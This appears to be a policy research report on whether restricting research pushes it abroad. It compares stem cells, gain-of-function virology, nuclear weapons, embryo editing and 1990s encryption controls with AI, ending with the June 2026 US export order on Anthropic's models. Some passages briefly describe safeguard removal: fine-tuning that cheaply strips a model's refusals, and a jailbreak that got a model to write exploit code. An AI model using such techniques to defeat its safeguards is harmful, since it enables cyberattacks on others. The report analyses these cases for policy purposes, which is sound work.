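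Waiting made sense because the government had presented the pause as temporary. HHS, the federal health department, said the aim was to develop a new policy, and BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the review should end in 2015. The pause lasted until NIH issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (December 2017). A scientist who expects to lose one year has little reason to move a laboratory, even if the delay turns out to be three. Nor did any state vote billions of dollars for research on making flu viruses more transmissible, as California had for stem cell research, which patients and their families had campaigned to fund.

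The lack of evidence for displacement is only weak evidence that none occurred. Only 11 projects remained under the pause throughout, so national totals wouldn't reveal whether two or three had continued abroad. The count by Schuerger and colleagues can't show whether projects moved, because it covers 22 years as a whole and includes much research that the pause never affected. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* discusses when the United States should do such research in countries with weaker safety rules, but that is a policy question, not evidence that projects moved. American money supported coronavirus research in Wuhan during these years, but the grant began before the pause, so the pause can't have been the reason for it.

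### Nuclear weapons

Leakage should be low for nuclear non-proliferation, because enriching uranium or producing plutonium requires large, conspicuous facilities, and nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. His fear does not establish how many would have them without the restrictions, and American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan probably also kept the number down. Still, the restrictions seem likely to have prevented some weapons programmes and not just moved them.

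When the system failed, it was usually because a country copied existing technology. The first Soviet bomb followed an American design that spies had obtained. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The buyers still had to build and run the plants, which took years and gave other governments a chance to intervene. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having made a bomb.

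Advanced weapons research has not moved to countries outside the treaty, but this proves little because the treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons. An American weapons designer did not have to leave New Mexico to keep working.

### Embryo editing

Countries treat laboratory research on edited embryos quite differently from attempts to produce a child, with different results. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars US federal funding for the laboratory research but does not ban it. Scientists in Guangzhou published the first experiments on editing human embryos in 2015, Britain licensed a project in 2016, and a group in Oregon published work funded with non-federal money in 2017. As with stem cells, private funds and permissive countries kept the research going. But federal funding was already unavailable when the editing technique was invented, so there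 is no earlier period of federal funding to compare.

Producing a child from an edited embryo is illegal or effectively impossible in most countries with the necessary clinics. Since the end of 2015, Congress has prevented the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had trained in the United States but already had a post in Shenzhen, and nothing suggests that he moved there because of American rules. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. As a result, no country became a lasting base for the work, at least openly.

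A related procedure did cross a border. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after a technique that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The clinic had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where the American rule did not apply. One determined doctor with a willing patient can find a gap between national rules, but it is much less clear that a whole field can, especially when couples can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by testing embryos instead.

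### Does restricted research usually stay where it is?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from history, arguing that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people, money and institutions, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation rarely reappears elsewhere. On this view, stopping a technology before it exists is easier than stopping its spread, because other countries can copy what has already worked. The distinction between inventing and copying is good and fits both PGP and nuclear weapons, but the usual examples support the broader claim less well.

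Nuclear power is the most common example. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and did not resume for about thirty years, while construction continued in France, South Korea and later China. Most new reactors still descend from designs of the 1950s and 1960s, which is some evidence that innovation slowed. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly and costs were rising, so regulation doesn't explain all of the slowdown.

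Critics of geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, have also had success. In 2024 Harvard researchers abandoned an outdoor experiment after years of opposition. But an American start-up had already released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, whose government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British state agency agreed to fund small outdoor trials. Opposition seems to have delayed the research and displaced some of it, but not ended it.

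Vaccines support the argument better. Russia approved a coronavirus vaccine in August 2020, before the large trials that Western regulators required, but Western companies did not move their research there. Laxer rules are of little use to a company whose staff, suppliers and main customers are elsewhere. The claim that regulators have almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers is too strong, since British researchers ran one for the coronavirus in 2021.

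Biological weapons make it harder to draw a simple lesson. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its programme. Anyone judging by public research in the 1980s would have concluded that the ban was working. Nobody has built proposed technologies such as spacecraft powered by nuclear explosions, but this is weak evidence about whether bans work, because probably few people would have paid for them anyway.

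### How far the wider set goes

These cases are enough to reject both the claim that restricted research always moves elsewhere and the claim that it never does. They support a few weaker generalisations, the most consistent being that cheaper work moves more readily. Cheap encryption tools moved within hours, while few satellite companies relocated and bomb programmes remained rare. Skill abroad seems necessary for displacement but not sufficient, because many countries could have taken over the paused virus experiments and there is little sign that they did.

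Comparing the two American funding limits suggests that support from other funders and the expected length of the rule also matter. Stem cell scientists faced an open-ended policy and had rich donors and sympathetic states to fund them, while virologists faced a pause that officials had described as temporary and had no obvious substitute for federal money. But the stem cell field was also far larger than the 21 virology projects, and fear of causing a pandemic may have discouraged virologists regardless of funding.

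The effect of international agreement is even harder to isolate. Countries are more willing to join a restriction when they do not badly want what it restricts, as with edited babies, so low leakage may reflect weak demand as much as the agreement.

None of the six cases has a reliable leakage rate. Researchers seriously tried to estimate what would have happened without the rule only in the stem cell case, and their estimates disagree. Five of the six cases centre on restrictions in the United States, a country that was unusually strong in most of these fields and may have been unusually hard to replace. Averaging the cases would be a mistake, and they are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a new restriction, starting with what it would cost someone else to do the work and whether anyone would pay.

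## Does AI capability work resemble cryptography, stem cell research or neither?

AI capability work, the research and engineering that makes models able to do more, partly resembles cryptography because published models and methods can be copied as easily as encryption code. Its most expensive part, training frontier models, resembles neither case. Training takes scarce chips, a great deal of electricity, billions of dollars and a skilled team, whereas a good cryptographer in the 1990s needed little more than a computer. The stem cell case is a poor guide to who would take over restricted AI work. Private money eventually helped keep stem cell research going, but private investors already pay for frontier AI, and a rule limiting training would bind them too.

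### Three kinds of AI work

| | Training a frontier model | Running or modifying published weights | Publishing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing it elsewhere | Billions of dollars | From almost nothing to a few million dollars | Almost nothing |
| Copying the result | Impossible unless the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them | Free | Free, though using a method may take many chips |
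| Skill outside the United States | Mainly in China | Widespread | Widespread |
| Who would pay | Investors and a few rich governments | Users | Universities and companies |
| Closest precedent | Large satellites | Encryption software | Cryptography papers |

Cost is the best reason to expect frontier training to stay where it is. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Even a tenth of that price would far exceed the cost of writing an encryption program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about a tenth for everyone else.

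But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, matching a given model takes an eighth as much computing two years later, even before chips get cheaper. A determined government can therefore build last year's model, even though the newest one keeps getting more expensive.

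Someone who had a sound 128-bit cipher in 1995 did not need a better one in 2000, so the Swiss cipher IDEA could fully replace an American one. An AI model, by contrast, loses value as better models appear, so a late imitation only partly replaces it for a customer who wants the best. The imitation may fully replace it for a criminal who needs only a certain level of ability. A restriction delays that criminal only until models of that level are easy to get.

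### Published weights

A model's weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Running the model is harder, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. These would cost roughly $2–3 million at the price per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. A company or government agency could afford that but most individuals could not, though smaller models run on ordinary computers.

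Modifying a model can be very cheap. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo much of this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Gomes describes an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem if the developer lets customers fine-tune. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, which is still a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

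Soon after the first American controls on chip exports, *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) pointed out that the controls could not stop people from adapting models whose weights were already public.

Like the copying of PGP abroad, much of this activity isn't displaced research. Removing a model's safeguards, for instance, makes it more dangerous but not more capable. Displacement depends on whether the people who hold the weights can build the next frontier model, and the weights alone don't give them the chips they would need.

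Published weights may reduce the money available for frontier training. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports, sceptically, a claim by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. Ball now works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is plausible, because investors will pay less for a model if a free one is nearly as good. If he is right, a restriction that pushed work from closed models to open ones could reduce total frontier work while making existing models harder to control.

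### Published methods

Research papers are the part of AI that most resembles academic cryptography. Scientists in many countries can read them, extend them and publish the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a government wanting to limit this could start with publication and research funding. It notes that the United States has long had a law for keeping inventions secret and has used it on hundreds of cryptography patents. Such secrecy orders did not prevent Swiss, Israeli and Australian cryptographers from doing good work of their own.

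AI methods depend more on equipment than cryptographic methods did. A programmer who read a description of the IDEA cipher could implement it at home and get its full benefit, but someone who learns how a company trained its best model still needs a similar computing cluster to reproduce it. Frontier developers also have unwritten practical experience, which Woodward and Rogoyski think money alone can't buy.

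### The argument from cryptography

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report on the dangers of AI, compares AI to cryptography in an appendix. Its main text argues that trying to prevent misuse only by limiting the spread of AI code is "unlikely to succeed fully", because some people won't comply and well-funded groups can steal the code.

This forecast is based on reasoning, not on measurements of what earlier controls achieved. Its conclusion follows but is modest. The encryption controls did not fully succeed either, yet they seem to have kept strong encryption from ordinary foreign users for about four years. The report was also about code, at a time when frontier training was far cheaper. If the cost of a training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite for the period since 2016, it rises about 1,100-fold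 in eight years. The 2018 report suggested studying whether governments could monitor AI hardware and whether companies could offer AI as a service without handing over the system. Both ideas are now standard replies to the cryptography analogy.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". He relies on a single historical account, by Kehl and colleagues, and says the encryption controls failed because people could easily copy code. This explains why encryption spread despite the controls, but not why the US government gave them up, which probably had more to do with pressure from industry.

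He also offers three pieces of recent evidence that restricting AI moves it out of sight:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- By 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them, and free tools let people run many of these at home.
- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools they had been told not to use.

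The smuggling is real leakage, but $160 million would pay for only 3% to 5% of a 100,000-chip cluster. One court case also can't show how much other networks smuggled. Nobody had restricted the models on Hugging Face, so its growth is not evidence of displacement. The survey covers employers' rules but doesn't measure how many employees obeyed them.

Gomes is right that one country can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. His broader claim, that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity into places with less oversight, is plausible, but his evidence doesn't show how much of it moves. He accepts that restrictions sometimes reduce real risks. He proposes building monitoring into AI chips, which would work only because AI, unlike encryption, depends on specialised hardware.

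Woodward and Rogoyski use cryptography as one of several precedents in a paper about whether countries can build their own AI. They write that export controls failed because knowledge spread through publications and open-source software while industry pressure grew, citing a standard history by Diffie and Landau. They add that the case shows how experts who move abroad can defeat a control. The evidence from the 1990s doesn't support this very well. For example, the programmers RSA hired in Australia were already there.

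They are more convincing when they answer the objection that controls on AI models are futile because the encryption controls failed. They reply that even if a restriction eventually fails, "it fails slowly", and a country without access for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime. This fits the encryption case better than the claim that the controls simply failed. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on AI may buy time but can no longer determine who leads.

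*Mind the Gap* (2024) also discusses the encryption controls, but its main objection is that AI has no distinct hardware or software that a government could restrict without interfering with ordinary computing. It recommends controlling training data instead. The objection is a good one for small models, which run on ordinary computers, but it is much weaker for frontier training, because a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips is easy to tell apart from an office network.

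### Withholding models and controlling chips

The developer of a closed model can cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US government order, because they send their requests to the company's servers and never receive the weights. Zimmermann could not have cut off people who already had PGP. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

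Developers can withhold a hosted model, which is a good reason to doubt that AI models are as uncontrollable as encryption code. It is a weaker reason to doubt that restrictions cause displacement, because withholding the model could give foreign competitors the same kind of opening that Brokat found among German banks.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest satellite navigation as a parallel, which seems to fit hosted models better than encryption does. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it. The possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe, Russia and China build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though Europe was an ally. However, a navigation system stays useful for years after it is built, while a government that wants its own frontier model has to keep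 spending more to keep up.

The case for controlling chips rests on how few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes monitoring AI chips as feasible, largely because their manufacture is so complex and centralised. Cryptography had no equivalent, since any personal computer could encrypt a message.

But this advantage could shrink. The same proposal warns that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity. It also points out that today's AI needs far more data to learn than a human does, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible. Chip controls would then have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to have the same effect. The monitoring devices that Gomes proposes building into new chips would also miss chips people already own, which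 will keep working for years.

### The exclusion for published weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put the weights of some AI models under export control for the first time. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not to published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong with almost the same title as Gomes's paper, several legal and policy analyses called this exclusion a paradox or a loophole.

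The exclusion resembles the exemption for published source code in the encryption rules of 2000. Requiring an American to get a licence before sending a foreigner a file achieves very little if the foreigner can download the same file from a public website. A company could escape the control by publishing its weights, but for a company that depends on selling access to its model, this would usually cost far more than applying for a licence.

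The LessWrong post compares the situation to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online. Weights are more like the factory's product, because someone who has them can use and adapt the model but would need the training methods, data and chips to make a better one.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so it had little chance to affect anyone. The administration did not replace the rule, but the laws that had authorised it remained in place, and the government used them for its order to Anthropic a year later.

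Open-weight models have since benefited from another exclusion. In August 2026 Tech Brew reported that a new voluntary White House review of AI models would cover only closed ones. One probable reason is that a safety review means little if anyone can later download the model and remove its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the review would leave out highly capable Chinese models that American companies use widely. The objection is fair if the review is meant to help the government learn what a model can do, because it could learn this even about a model it can't control.

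### Are weights speech?

In the encryption cases, at least some courts held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Vagle (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether this protection extends to model weights, but that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

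The main argument against First Amendment protection for model weights is that people don't read them. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. On this view they resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on in Bernstein's case. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it clearly protects research publications.

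Another article in Lawfare argues for strong First Amendment protection because language models are made from human expression and are models of it. Courts would then apply their strictest test to restrictions, though the article accepts that some regulation could survive. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, arguing that a chatbot's opinions are not really messages from one person to another, since its developer may reject them. It doesn't claim that the First Amendment is irrelevant to AI.

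Some arguments concern a model's outputs rather than its weights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Americans' right to receive information and on the choices companies make when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. He may be right about outputs, but it would not follow that anyone has a right to export the weights.

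The popular version of the argument is weaker. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) reasons that code is speech, AI models are code, and the government therefore may not control them. It says the Ninth Circuit affirmed that code is speech in Bernstein's case, but the court later withdrew that ruling. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* says courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances. Even full protection as speech would allow some regulation.

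Rozenshtein's distinction between what people read and what machines execute seems the most persuasive, because it follows the reasoning that won protection for source code. But the outcome is uncertain enough to make Vagle's advice sensible. Judging by the Ninth Circuit's objections to the encryption rules, the protections might be clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court. The order to Anthropic came without published criteria, and *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called it a prior restraint.

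If courts protect papers more strongly than weights, the law will restrict the work that is easiest to move the most. An American government could probably limit large training runs, which mostly involve buying and operating equipment, more easily than it could stop scientists from publishing methods. Companies might still use Barthold's argument about the choice of training data to challenge such limits in court.

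### Could other funders or countries take over?

A federal funding limit like the one on stem cell research would have little effect on frontier AI, because companies pay for it. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026.

A serious limit on frontier training would therefore have to bind private companies. Neither precedent did this, and both left ample room for the work to continue in the United States, so they don't show what happens when a government prevents that.

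US states could not easily do for AI capability work what California did for stem cells, because a state can replace federal grants but can't authorise something that federal law forbids. The sums are also very different. California's original $3 billion for stem cells would buy one 100,000-chip cluster at the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's cost range.

Allied countries would probably welcome frontier developers, as Britain and Singapore welcomed stem cell scientists. Several have budgets for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under their own control. But their programmes are small by frontier standards or depend on American suppliers:

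- Britain has excellent researchers, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much.
- The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Even together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000.
- The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

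AI companies that left the United States, as CounterPunch urges, for a country that promises not to interfere with them would still need advanced chips. Washington already restricts the export of these chips, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, can't make its own. Stem cell research was easier to move in this respect, because an Israeli laboratory could make its own cell lines. Many national AI projects also have ties to other countries. About 70% of those in an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski have at least one foreign partner, and most of these partners are American.

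Allied countries are therefore unlikely to take over much frontier training soon against American wishes. They could take over a good deal with American consent. Over a decade or more, they might also reduce their dependence, as they did with satellite navigation. China is the main exception, because it already has frontier developers and a government with little reason to follow American rules.

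### Would researchers change methods instead?

Few American stem cell scientists seem to have switched to adult or animal cells because of the 2001 policy. AI researchers might switch methods more readily, because the alternatives could lead to the same result. A company that wants a model to write better software may not care whether the improvement comes from more chips or a better algorithm.

The obvious alternatives to training on large clusters are to train smaller models, fine-tune published ones and look for algorithms that need less computing. Researchers could also try different approaches to AI, such as copying the structure of the brain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow governments to restrict other approaches if they looked likely to produce superintelligence. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce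 than a limit on large clusters, because nobody knows how much equipment the other approaches would need.

How a government defines its limit would influence what researchers switch to. The 2001 policy favoured old cell lines, and a limit on computing operations would favour efficient training. Suppose a government prohibited training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the rule began would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. Developers could then build considerably better models within the limit. A fixed limit would mostly delay capability work unless the government kept lowering it.

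That calculation assumes that the restriction wouldn't slow the improvement in algorithms, but it might, because researchers probably need large experiments to find out which ideas still work in large models. Induced pluripotent stem cells gave researchers an alternative to embryonic ones, but they probably owed little to the American limits, so they give little reason to expect a restriction to produce its own substitute.

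## What did the AI export controls of 2026 displace?

The American export controls of June 2026 probably moved some customers to other AI models for a few weeks, but they seem unlikely to have displaced much research. They withheld two of Anthropic's models from users for less than three weeks and left the company free to develop new ones. They may have done more to damage foreign customers' trust in American suppliers, though commentators' evidence at the time was mostly advertising and opinion. In October China proposed its own export controls. These could matter more in the long run, because many people who can't or won't use American models turn to Chinese open-weight ones.

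### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

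The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

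Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

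The two sides described this finding differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

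This is an argument from foreign availability, like the one software companies had made about encryption. If a foreign attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model, withholding Fable achieved little. The tests are relevant evidence, but they come from the company whose product was offline. They also show only that other models could do what the Amazon report had demonstrated, and do not rule out that a better jailbreak would have revealed something worse. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

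Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the two sides could disagree even if they accepted the same tests. A government can restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's objection matters only under the first approach. The second is easier to administer because officials don't have to track every other model, and Hoefer argues that waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, so the second approach could lead to very broad controls. President Clinton chose something close to the second approach for encryption in 1996, when he exempted officials from considering foreign availability.

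### The conditions of release

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It agreed to work with other developers on a shared, voluntary safety standard.

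These changes outlasted the order, so the order affected how carefully Anthropic handled the model for longer than it affected who could use it. But the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Some customers therefore got Fable back but still used Opus 4.8 for part of their work.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

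It is unclear whether remote use of a hosted model counts as an export, because export law developed around goods, files and technical knowledge that pass from one party to another.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might obtain a product. This notice, which the department calls an "is-informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

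Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates control of a model's weights from control of its answers and of access to it. Export law fits weights best, because they are a file that someone could send abroad. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, since ordinary customers never receive the weights. Some answers might also count as controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. The case for controlling all access is weaker, since most requests have nothing to do with weapons. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate the dangerous requests from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

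The Commerce Department's own earlier advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can already apply export controls to remote use. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. All three were still on its website in June 2026. That January, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown argues that nobody would need the bill if the department already had this power. That seems weaker evidence than the three opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt.

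The government's best argument rests on the "deemed exports" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that on this reasoning, letting a foreigner use a model resembles giving them controlled technical knowledge. The comparison is reasonable for a request that produces a working cyberattack, but much less convincing for a Canadian who wants help with a legal document. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule, which names particular countries, to all foreigners.

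Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had carried out the consultation that the law requires for emerging technologies, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the control. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He warned that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

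Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had similarly faded after the government changed them.

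### Comparisons with the 1990s

Several commentators saw the AI controls as a return of the encryption controls. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) remembers ordering a CD of the free operating system OpenBSD from Sri Lanka about 25 years earlier. It came with a T-shirt that had the source code of an encryption program printed on the back. Weeraman says the order to Anthropic used the same deemed-export doctrine as the encryption rules. This is legally correct and is the closest link between the two cases.

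Weeraman's account of what the encryption controls achieved is less convincing. Weeraman argues that the controls "only bound American vendors and their overseas customers" because strong encryption already existed abroad. But American companies dominated foreign software markets, so these customers were most of the people the controls were meant to affect.

The New Indian Express's *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* describes how PGP's source code left the United States as a book, and says the rules mostly handicapped American firms while the mathematics spread anyway. The mathematics did spread, but strong encryption took years longer to reach ordinary software. The article also treats the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn decision in Bernstein's case as settled law. Hoefer argues nearly the opposite, that the same litigation established the government's power to control intangible code. That also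 goes too far, because the leading appeal decision never ruled on whether the encryption rules were valid.

The comparison is weakest on displacement. Unlike foreigners who had PGP, Anthropic's foreign customers had no copy of the model to keep using and could build only on the answers they had already received.

The encryption rules also restricted some research directly, but the order to Anthropic did not restrict publication or training. It kept the company's foreign employees from using its two newest models for two weeks, which could have disrupted their work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a ban shuts out most engineers at American AI companies, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. But many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, and Rozenshtein's reading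 suggests that the rule would not apply to them. The share of staff shut out is therefore lower, perhaps much lower.

The length of the restrictions matters even more. The encryption rules lasted long enough for companies such as Brokat to build a business around them. The AI restrictions lasted 18 days, which was too short for anyone to do the same. We therefore can't learn from this episode whether a lasting ban on foreign access to American models would create foreign competitors, as the encryption rules sometimes did.

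### What moved in those 18 days?

Most customers who lost Fable probably switched to another American model or waited. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few people could have depended on it. Legion told the court that Fable was integral to its platform and that losing it caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion's Canadian developers lost access to Fable, but they could still use Anthropic's older models, on which the company must have relied until 9 June.

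Most customers couldn't use the better American alternative, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 model. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming permanent. The White House's move was a request, although Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as extending the restrictions to OpenAI.

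Some of the lost work was safety research. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. The institute could not move this work elsewhere, because it would learn little about Fable by testing another company's model. If the work resumed in July, the order delayed it by a few weeks.

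Graylin and Rosenwasser make the strongest claim for displacement, saying that three events were no coincidence. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and promised users access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen model. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

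The order may well have influenced when these organisations announced their models and how they advertised them, but it can't have prompted the research, because nobody develops a competitive model in a day. The selling points in their advertisements, like those in the Finnish and Estonian encryption advertisements of the 1990s, don't show why the products were developed.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. But their article appeared on 1 July, so at most a few weeks of this rise could have followed the order. OpenRouter's customers also want to switch easily between models, so they are a poor guide to other users.

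Company records could hold better evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to note when they lost access and which model they used instead. Such records from enough companies would show which models they switched to and whether they switched back in July. A researcher would still have to separate users who switched because of the order from those who would have moved to GLM-5.2 anyway.

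The order could also displace work later, by changing what people expect. *The New Indian Express* compares American AI to a shop whose owner answers to another country's government, and argues that India spends too little on research to replace it. India's research spending has been below 0.7% of national income for years, against about 2.4% in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect foreign governments and companies to look for other suppliers. This is plausible, especially since Kessler said the government could use its powers again. But Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had reasons to build national models before June, so only an increase in such projects would count as displacement.

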